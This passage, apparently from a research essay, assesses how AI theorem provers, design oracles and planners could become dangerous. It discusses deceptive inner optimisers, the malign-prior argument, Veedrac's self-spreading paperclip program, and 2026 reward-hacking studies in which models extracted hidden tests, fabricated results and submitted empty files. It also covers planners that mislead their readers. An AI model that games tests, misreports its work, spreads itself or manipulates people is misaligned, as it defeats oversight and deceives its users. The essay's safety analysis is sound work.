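An inner optimiser that behaves well only because it is ignorant is more worrying. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to reduce the amount of stuff in existence. It wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt completely, so it cleans well until it learns that this is false. An ignorant solver could have a similar objective, and no test would reveal it while the solver remained ignorant. A long record of safe behaviour on theorems is therefore weak evidence about what the same solver would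 do once its owner connected it to real-world data.

They consider a system especially dangerous if it learns enough about its training to behave as though it shared the intended objective while pursuing another. To benefit from this, the system has to work out that training is selecting among possible versions of it. A solver might get hints of this from restarts and the order of its problems, but much less information than a language model gets from reading about machine learning.

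Hubinger and colleagues offered theoretical arguments, not examples, and noted that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was an inner optimiser. The Sokoban network of 2025, which learned to plan without a built-in planner, is good evidence that training can produce internal search in a small game. It isn't evidence that objectives drift, since the network planned to do what its trainers rewarded. AlphaProof's progress is harder to interpret. Training greatly reduced the amount of tree search it needed, but this may have come from better guesses, internal search or both.

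An inner optimiser can arise without any real-world data, but its objective can only concern things that the network represents. If the network represents only statements and proof steps, the objective can't concern anything outside the checker. Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned about optimisers whose objectives and search methods carry over to the real world. A solver's objective and search methods could carry over only if it had a model of that world.

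### Agents inside a universal prior

A solver that guesses which sub-goals will pay off is making predictions. The idealised method of prediction is the Solomonoff prior, which gives a string *s* the probability

$$M(s) = \sum_{q \text{ outputs } s} 2^{-\ell(q)},$$

where the sum covers every program *q* that outputs the string. Christiano's argument about hostile beings in other worlds, which came up earlier, is about this prior. Mark Xu (2020) set out its steps in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*:

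1. The prior weights programs only by their length, however long they run.
2. Some very short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws.
3. Given enough time, intelligent agents evolve in some of these universes and gain control over more and more of them.
4. The agents work out that their universe is simple, and that someone elsewhere may be using its output to make predictions.
5. They arrange for part of that output to predict the other world correctly, which gives their program more weight. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, they change it to suit themselves.

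Xu uses an invented programming language to explain why the shortest program that predicts our world might work by running another program. The language is ordinary Python, except that the programmer has to type every letter ten times. It has one command that runs quoted text as normal Python, so the shortest way to write almost any program is to use that command. If the invented language had some safety feature that Python lacks, nearly all the shortest programs would bypass it.

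Xu estimates that a program for a universe with intelligent life would be surprisingly short, between 10 and 1,000 bytes. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, takes between 6 and 96 bytes to program, depending on the language. Xu allows another 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a rule that reads the output. By comparison, the data behind an important real-world decision would contain at least a megabyte of information.

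The agents also have an advantage over an honest predictor, because they don't need to be right about every possible world. Xu guesses that they could concentrate on one universe in a million to one in a billion, and on one decision in a thousand. Together these choices would multiply their weight by 10^9 to 10^12, so their program could be 30 to 40 bits longer than an honest one and still have as much influence.

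One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then starts to cheat must be longer than one that only predicts correctly. Xu replies that the cheating adds nothing to the length, because the agents think of it themselves and nobody has to write it into the program.

The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different problem in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*. No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly, so agents inside a program can neither use it nor simulate somebody else using it. They would have to understand it well enough to control its predictions, with far less computing power than it takes to use it. One reply is that there are nearly always faster and slower ways to solve the same problem, and that the agents only need a more efficient method than the system they are trying to influence.

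Cole Wyeth (2025) initially rejected the argument but takes it more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. The prior doesn't include the information that it is running on a computer. Its data might come from the inside of a star, so an honest program needs bits to specify a sensor on an inhabited planet. The agents don't need most of those bits, because they are only interested in places where someone makes decisions.

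Even so, Wyeth lists many conditions. The agents' universe has to be simple, yet produce intelligent life fairly quickly and contain enough computing power for a huge number of simulations. The agents have to care a great deal about influencing other universes, and may have to coordinate with rivals. Our own universe has to be computable and preferably simple. Wyeth concludes that the argument isn't obviously flawed, but guesses that the prior probably isn't hostile in practice.

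A real solver would have to limit the length and running time of the programs it considers. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one commenter argued that such a predictor still behaves sensibly, because its total error can't exceed that of any efficient program it considers by much more than that program's length. But hostile agents might need only a few well-timed errors. Assigning a one-in-a-million chance to something that then happens adds about 20 bits of error, so a limit of 1,000 bits allows fifty such mistakes. Another commenter argued that a program with goals could wait any length of time before making a false prediction.

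Such mistakes matter much less for a solver of formal problems, because its predictions only determine what it tries next. A hostile program could waste the solver's time or influence which valid proof it finds, but it couldn't get a sound checker to accept a false theorem. The hostile program would also take far too long to run, as Dmytry's universe would.

Unlike an ordinary inner optimiser, agents in a simulated universe could know about minds, machines and deception without any data about our world, because they would have learned about them in their own. But they couldn't deduce our languages or the habits of a particular operator. In Xu's version, the megabyte of data helps them identify who is deciding what. A proof checker's verdicts are the same in every universe, so the agents could hardly use them to identify a target. This mechanism therefore also needs real-world data to become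 a serious danger, even though it could produce agents without that data.

### When a solver needs more computing power

More computing power nearly always helps a solver that is stuck, but how much it helps depends on how the solver searches. With ten options at each step, a solver that tries every sequence can find proofs only six steps longer when it has a million times as many computers. In universal search, the same increase lets it find programs about 20 bits longer. Giving the solver a good statement to prove halfway through doubles the length of proof it can manage, with almost no extra computation. So for most hard problems, better ideas help more than better hardware, although AlphaProof's gains from extra computing time showed that hardware is still useful.

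A solver can benefit from more computers without trying to get them. To divide a fixed amount of computing time among its sub-goals, it only needs to estimate which are worth more time. To increase that amount, it would need either a ready-made command for getting more machines or the knowledge of hardware that the solver in the Riemann hypothesis catastrophe is assumed to have.

However, search can exploit physical effects that it doesn't represent. Soares describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a simple evolutionary method to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. One of the resulting designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. It didn't use the capacitors that human designers rely on.

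The method had no model of radio waves, but it tried its designs on a real circuit board, so every test result depended on the real world. It couldn't have found this design on a simulated board with no radio signals. If a stuck solver's score depended on how much it got done in an hour, it might find operations by chance that speed up its computer. This is another reason to count computing steps instead of time.

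Soares also explains how unlimited brute force could go wrong, using the example of a box that asks questions and scores the answers. A program could treat every possible short program as a hypothesis about the box, then choose the actions that the hypotheses not yet ruled out predict will score highest. It would become very good at answering questions, provided that nothing could damage the box. Otherwise, its best plan would probably be to break the box open and alter it to always give full marks.

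This plan requires actions that can affect the box and a hypothesis that predicts their effects. A prover should have no such actions if it can only submit proof steps and its checker runs on a separate computer. In general, a solver's need for computing power becomes dangerous only if the solver has real-world data, or if its designers have left it a way to get more computing power and reward it for the result.

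### An answer that acts

The LessWrong user Veedrac argues in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) that a system with no goals can be just as dangerous as one with goals, because a very good answer to an ordinary question may itself be an agent.

Veedrac imagines a language model that its developer has every reason to trust. It has no goals of its own and no memory between questions, and it can't do more coherent thinking than a person could in about ten seconds. It doesn't know what day it is or which computer it's running on. The developer asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the developer asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program. The program prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again to write code for each one, and runs all the code.

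The developer reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac then considers what might have happened if the developer had run it. The program might have crashed or ordered an annoying number of paperclips. But the output of one copy of the model might also have included a comment that the copies were badly coordinated and a suggestion to tell later ones how much time was left. To do this, its code would have to recreate the program that called it, which could then be improved further. In this scenario, the programs spread to other computers on the local network, because the machine's command history shows how to reach them. One branch starts to record results in a database, works much better than the others and shuts them down.

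The model wrote the program because it was good at answering questions and a program that keeps trying different ideas is a good way to get paperclips, not because it had a goal of its own. Forbidding specific answers doesn't help much. If the developer bans programs that call the model, it can suggest a program that calls a different model. If the developer only accepts advice about building a factory, the advice may still lead to self-replicating machines.

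Veedrac's story is a good reply to anyone who thinks a system without goals must be safe. It is less convincing as a forecast, since the programs have to keep working despite many mistakes of their own, and somebody has to run the first one. The story also depends on real-world knowledge throughout. The model has learned from human text that language models exist, how to call one from a program and how to order things online. Even then, it can reach other computers only because someone left instructions. A solver limited to proof steps couldn't even start writing this program, and "get lots of paperclips" isn't a formal problem.

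### Long tasks and wanting

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Soares argues that wanting is difficult to avoid in a system that can carry out long tasks. He defines "want" purely by behaviour. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many different obstacles. We wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

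Soares thinks that an AI's failure at long tasks and its apparent lack of desires, in this sense, are more or less the same fact. Long projects in the real world involve many surprises. A system that switched to a new target after every setback would rarely finish anything, so one that does finish must keep returning to the same target. He adds, with less argument, that this target needn't be the one its designers trained it on. For example, humans evolved to want things that helped them reproduce, but later invented birth control. People who try to shut down a system that is good at overcoming obstacles become another obstacle between it and its target.

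Some evidence links persistence with success. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.95 between scores on a simple test of adaptability and scores on a well-known programming benchmark. The researchers describe their results as preliminary, and the correlation may partly reflect general ability. The tests also did not measure whether systems would pursue a target nobody had given them or resist being switched off.

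Soares's definition applies to a theorem prover too. A prover that finds a proof despite thousands of dead ends wants a proof in his sense, just as a chess program that wins however its opponent plays wants checkmate. But the dead ends and the opponent's moves are all inside the task environment, so getting better at overcoming them doesn't make either program better at overcoming its owner. His argument is about systems that have to find their way through a large and surprising world, and so have to learn about it. Wanting the answer isn't dangerous in a solver that searches very hard in a small and fully specified space, unless the solver also learns about something outside that space.

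A critical review posted below Soares's argument accepts the link between long tasks and wanting but denies that it makes disaster inevitable. An AI might want both to finish its task and to act with integrity, and the desire for integrity could outweigh the other when they conflict. Its wants might have a form that doesn't make betrayal attractive in new situations. Or people could avoid building systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and instead use oracles whose answers humans put into practice.

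Other critics gave more weight to the oracle. If someone asks it to design a fusion power plant, the goal is in the question, and the oracle needs no goal of its own beyond giving a good answer. People can deal with surprises during construction and ask further questions. Together, the people and the oracle then have wants in Soares's sense, but the people supply them.

This is a fair reply to the claim that long-range ability always comes with independent desires. But the oracle still needs a model of the real world, like any program that gives good practical advice. It may need a better one than an agent on site would, because the agent could discover problems as they arose.

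## What harder problems do to the answers

A theorem prover and an oracle that designs power plants may search in much the same way, but people have to check their answers very differently. If a proof passes a sound checker, the theorem is true, but a power plant design can pass every test in a simulator and still be bad, because somebody first had to turn "a good power plant" into conditions that a program can test.

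### From a wish to a specification

The *specification gap* is the difference between what people want and what their specification requires. It exists even in mathematics, where AlphaProof's translator often misstated problems that have a single intended meaning. Designs are harder to specify. An engineer who asks for a lighter wing also wants one that doesn't corrode or shake itself apart, that a factory can build and that fits into existing hangars. She may not think of some of these conditions until a design violates them. Even a formal proof that the wing will hold covers only the equations in the specification, so if they leave out ice, the proof doesn't show that the wing will hold when ice forms on it.

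*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the gap is unavoidable for aims like satisfying human preferences, because nobody can define them exactly in mathematical terms. The paper adds that a trained system won't fully satisfy even the objective its developers wrote down. The network may be too small to represent the best solution, the training data are only a sample of the inputs it will later receive, and training stops before it finds the best settings. A checker largely guards against these training errors because it tests each answer separately, but it can't fix a bad specification.

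Maier and colleagues worry mainly about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it. They think that developers can't work out in advance where further optimisation starts to do harm, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on how far anyone optimises it. They call the worst outcome a plausible default and don't claim to have proved it. Their argument about losing control concerns systems that act on their own, but Goodhart's law can also apply to a solver that only submits answers.

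Suppose a fraction *g* of all candidates solve the problem as people meant it, and a fraction *e* pass the test in some way nobody intended. If the solver tries candidates at random until one passes, the probability that its answer exploits a gap is

$$\frac{e}{g+e}.$$

Let *e* be one in a million. On an easy problem, where one candidate in a thousand is a genuine solution, about 0.1% of accepted answers exploit a gap. On a harder problem, where only one in a billion is genuine, 99.9% do. A weak solver that gives up on the harder problem after a thousand attempts will nearly always return nothing, while a solver that makes ten million attempts will nearly always return an answer that exploits a gap.

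These numbers are only an illustration, because real solvers don't guess at random. But for real solvers too, genuine solutions get rarer as problems get harder, while gaps in the test usually don't. When a theorem is stated correctly and the checker is sound, *e* is zero, so a harder theorem just takes longer to prove.

Asking for the best design is riskier than asking for one that is good enough. For example, a simulator might misjudge the strength of each wing by a random amount, typically 2%, with errors that follow the normal curve. If a solver picks the highest-scoring of a thousand equally strong wings, the simulator will on average have overrated that wing by about 6.5%. The figure rises to nearly 10% with a million wings and about 12% with a billion, even though the winner is no stronger.

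### A circuit that worked in one room

The oscillator that Bird and Layzell evolved in 2002 shows how a specification can fail. An engineer wants an oscillator to produce a regular signal by itself, on any board of the same type and in any location. A search can instead measure whether the output of one board in one room rises and falls regularly. The evolutionary method only had to score well on that measurement, and one of its solutions was the radio receiver that amplified a signal from a nearby computer.

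This circuit passed the test, but it would have been useless to the engineer because its signal would stop as soon as somebody switched off the computer or carried the board to another room. The test didn't require the circuit to produce the signal itself, presumably because nobody expected it to come from anywhere else.

*MIRI's Approach* argues that if the researchers had tested their method only on a virtual board with the features they considered relevant, they would not have noticed the problem however long they tested. A search method's good record in simulation is therefore poor evidence of what it will find on real hardware. Simulators can also create new problems. If a simulator treats all components of one type as identical, the search may find a circuit that depends on two delays being exactly equal, which no factory can guarantee.

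Testing each design on several boards, inside a metal box that blocks radio waves, would have closed this gap. But people can only close gaps they have thought of, and a stronger search is likely to find others.

### Harder tasks and cheating in 2026

AI researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system gets a high score by exploiting its test instead of doing the task. Most of the evidence for this in current models comes from programming tasks and games.

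In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In its intermediate submissions for one task, it included code that revealed the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

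The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores the attempts that involved cheating. If they count as failures, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). If they are left out, it is 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and if they count as successes, it is over 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating also left no data for several of the long tasks, so METR must have flagged every attempt at them. That fits the idea that harder tasks bring more cheating, though long tasks aren't always hard. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions also affects the rate of cheating.

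Investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July had spent days trying to get a scorer to accept cheats (Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

Experiments that deliberately vary the difficulty are more informative about the cause. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had five language models play Wordle, the Towers of Hanoi and the 15-Puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The models could also browse files where the researchers had planted the solution and a buggy copy of the game's code. The researchers made the games harder by allowing fewer guesses, adding disks or shuffling the tiles more. Most models exploited the planted material more often as the difficulty rose. Each combination of model,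 game and difficulty had only ten runs, so the individual rates are rough.

Forbidding hacks outright made them less frequent but didn't eliminate them. In a separate test, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. A model often needed several games to find the planted solution, but once it had cheated, it almost always cheated again.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models longer jobs, such as processing data in several steps. The models used exploits in 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) of runs. Models with rates near zero cheated more on harder versions of the tasks. One job was to prepare some data, train a predictor on it and report the predictor's accuracy. The program that accepted submissions checked only that the report contained numbers and that a predictor file existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read this program,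 made up plausible numbers and submitted an empty file.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and judges classified 57.1% of the final solutions as reward hacking. The rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000, probably because more data makes an honest solution easier to find. But it was only 16.3% on a "no-signal" task, where there was presumably no honest solution to find, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) compared eight models on twenty programming tasks and found that more models tended to cheat on the tasks with the most variable scores. Variable scores suggest that a task is at the edge of what the models can do. A task far beyond their ability would have steady scores, so this measure can't show how models behave when they have no chance of succeeding.

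More capable models don't necessarily cheat more. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend over time, and among Anthropic's reasoning models the rate fell as ability rose, although cheating may have moved to harder tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute caught five recent models cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of their cybersecurity test runs and found no clear link with capability, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These results are compatible with the formula, in which difficulty is relative to the solver. A better solver finds genuine solutions to problems that weaker ones couldn't solve, but its owner then gives it harder problems.

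### Exploiting a test without knowing what a test is

All these models learned from human text, and many of their tricks depend on what they learned. One model in *Coding or Cheating?* reasoned that benchmarks copy a project as it was before its programmers fixed a bug, and inferred that the project's stored history might still contain the fix.

The connection with human text may extend to models' internal activity. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used everyday stories, none about cheating, to find a pattern of activity inside language models that corresponds to a task going badly. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, this signal rose in the turns before a model cheated. Reducing it moderately made one model, Qwen3.6-27B, cheat less, but reducing it further made the model treat failed tests as passed. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal didn't distinguish runs with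 cheating from honest failures, so it isn't a reliable warning by itself.

A solver that has never received real-world data would have no information about benchmarks or where programmers keep their answers. If it can only submit candidates to a checker, it also has no files to search. Together, these two limits would rule out most of what METR observed. Schmidhuber's OOPS solved the Towers of Hanoi without cheating, but it had no planted solution to read. Limiting access also helps with models trained on real-world data. Thaman cut the exploit rate by 87.7% with simple changes to the environment, such as removing files that the task didn't require, and the models succeeded just as often.

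The empty file is different because it passed a test that checked too little. A solver with no concept of a predictor could find the same answer by trial and error, as Bird and Layzell's method found its radio receiver. Lack of knowledge may even make this kind of failure more likely. A language model has enough information about wings to infer that nobody wants one that melts in the sun, even if the specification doesn't mention temperature. A solver without that information has only the specification as a guide to what people want, so it has no basis for preferring a sensible answer to an absurd one that also passes.

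For a solver without a built-in world model, the main lesson of the 2026 results is that even professional test designers leave gaps in their tests.

### Answers too long to inspect

When no program can fully test an answer, people have to read it, and they soon run out of time. A plan with 20 uncertain events, each with two possible outcomes, can unfold in more than a million ways. If only one of these is disastrous, a reader who checks a thousand at random has about a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

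Yudkowsky raised a related problem in his reply to Karnofsky. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could recommend a pawn move, but the full explanation would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. Similarly, a planning oracle might recommend a DNA sequence that makes a cancer-curing protein, and no human could verify that the protein folds as the oracle claims.

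An explanation isn't always necessary, however. Laboratories can make the protein and test it on cells and animals before any patient takes it. These trials are slow and can miss rare or delayed effects, but they don't require anyone to understand the oracle's reasoning. A plan to reform a country's economy can't be tested this way, because the country has only one economy.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that a program like Google Maps can use shortcuts in its search and still guarantee that its route is at most, say, 10% longer than the best one. Nobody has such a guarantee for general plans. The plan a search returns depends on the goal and on which plans the search finds easily, so people can't foresee the side effects just by knowing the goal.

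Reading the solver's reasoning as well as its answer can help people check its work. In 72% of the reward-hacking episodes that Thaman recorded, the model explained in its written reasoning why it was taking the shortcut. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR added that a later model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suspect that longer and harder tasks may push models towards reasoning that people can't follow. If so, reading the reasoning would become less useful just as answers became too long to check in other ways.

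### Plans that people carry out

Karnofsky defends tool AI on the grounds that people inspect a plan before anyone uses it. Stuart Armstrong examined this defence in *Tools versus agents*. Suppose somebody asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it finds two effective plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent might start killing, whereas a tool would display both plans with their likely consequences, and people would choose the cure.

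Armstrong doubted that the list would be so short or so clear. The first thousand entries might all be ways of killing or lobotomising people. Even that list would be useful, because the designers could correct the goal and try again. But an efficient plan is more likely to consist of steps such as funding a certain laboratory, emailing a certain politician or typing a long series of commands. People can't judge such a plan from its steps, so they depend on the tool's summary.

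This moves the difficulty to defining a good summary. If the criterion is that people will later agree the summary was accurate, a plan could satisfy it by altering their minds. People also can't choose a criterion by comparing summaries, because they don't know what the summaries describe. They could practise on toy problems, but Armstrong didn't expect the results to carry over to plans that affect the whole future of humanity.

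Yudkowsky made the same point by asking what the planner should maximise. One forum user had imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle truthfully replies that the patient will soon die of it, because it predicts that this news will lead the patient to suicide, which would get rid of the disease at no cost. So rewarding only accurate explanations isn't enough. If the planner instead maximises good outcomes, it may give a false explanation that leads people to do what it rates as good. If it maximises happiness, it may persuade them to take drugs.

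Armstrong's most original objection concerns plans that people can stop. If a plan began with the murder of named individuals, people would abandon it after the first few murders, so it wouldn't achieve its goal. A planner that takes this into account will favour plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. It will also favour plans that rely on its own help, because a superintelligent AI is the most useful resource available. Armstrong concluded that the plans will therefore favour some futures for the tool over others, even though the tool itself may have no preferences about its future.

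Whether this follows depends on what the planner predicts. It could score a plan *a* on the assumption that people carry it out exactly:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_a\; U(\text{outcome if people carry out } a).$$

Or it could score a message *m* by everything that happens once people have read it:

$$m^{*} = \arg\max_m\; U(\text{outcome if people read } m).$$

A planner benefits from being seductive only if it scores messages. One commenter on Armstrong's post argued that a tool doesn't score messages, because its task is to report correctly which plans score highest, whether or not anybody uses them. Such a planner would list the murders in its plans, and people would refuse to carry them out.

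That is a good reply, but the distinction is hard to maintain. People misunderstand instructions, get tired and change their minds, so plans that assume perfect obedience often fail. Developers who want better advice will tend to include readers' reactions in the prediction, or to train the planner on what happened after people used its earlier plans. Either change makes persuasion part of what the planner optimises.

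Other commenters defended the tool. One suggested that a planner which predicts its readers' reactions would have to make its plans more reasonable, because operators won't accept a plan to kill everybody. This would rule out obviously terrible plans, but not ones whose faults are hard to see. Another thought that Karnofsky had a more transparent and much less powerful system in mind, and that a series of simpler AIs could help people monitor a complex one.

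Armstrong concluded that a tool is only slightly safer than an agent. That seems too harsh for a short, reversible plan, such as a driving route, because people can stop as soon as they see a problem. His conclusion is more convincing for a plan that takes years and shows its faults only at the end. Yudkowsky didn't claim that any particular failure was certain, and he admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely how much safety human approval adds.

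A solver with no model of people can't deliberately choose a seductive plan, but it also can't make a useful plan involving people unless somebody puts information about them into the problem. A commenter on Armstrong's post similarly argued that adding physics to a proposed "Math Oracle" would make it useful for engineering, but adding enough detail about the Earth and its people could make it very dangerous.

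### The risks of five kinds of problem

The main dangers change with the kind of problem, although the order is not a strict ranking. Factoring an encryption key can do more damage than building a bad bridge.

| Kind of problem | Knowledge needed | Size of answer | Means of checking | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed theorem | Rules of logic | One bit, or up to millions of lines if people keep the proof | A proof checker | People state the wrong theorem or misuse a correct answer |
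| Suggested theorem | Rules of logic and a stock of definitions | A statement with its definitions, plus the proof | A proof checker for the proof, people for the definitions | A true theorem rests on a misleading definition |
| Design tested in simulation | The equations and constants in the simulator | Up to millions of parts | As many simulated tests as the budget allows | The design exploits errors in the simulator |
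| Design for the physical world | Measured properties of materials, and the conditions of use | The design, plus instructions for building it | Prototypes and trials, which are slow and few | The design depends on something, or causes something, that nobody tested |
| Long plan involving people | Detailed knowledge of people, institutions and machines | More possible courses than anyone can read | Human judgement of a summary, then the results | The plan misleads people, or they notice its faults too late to stop it |
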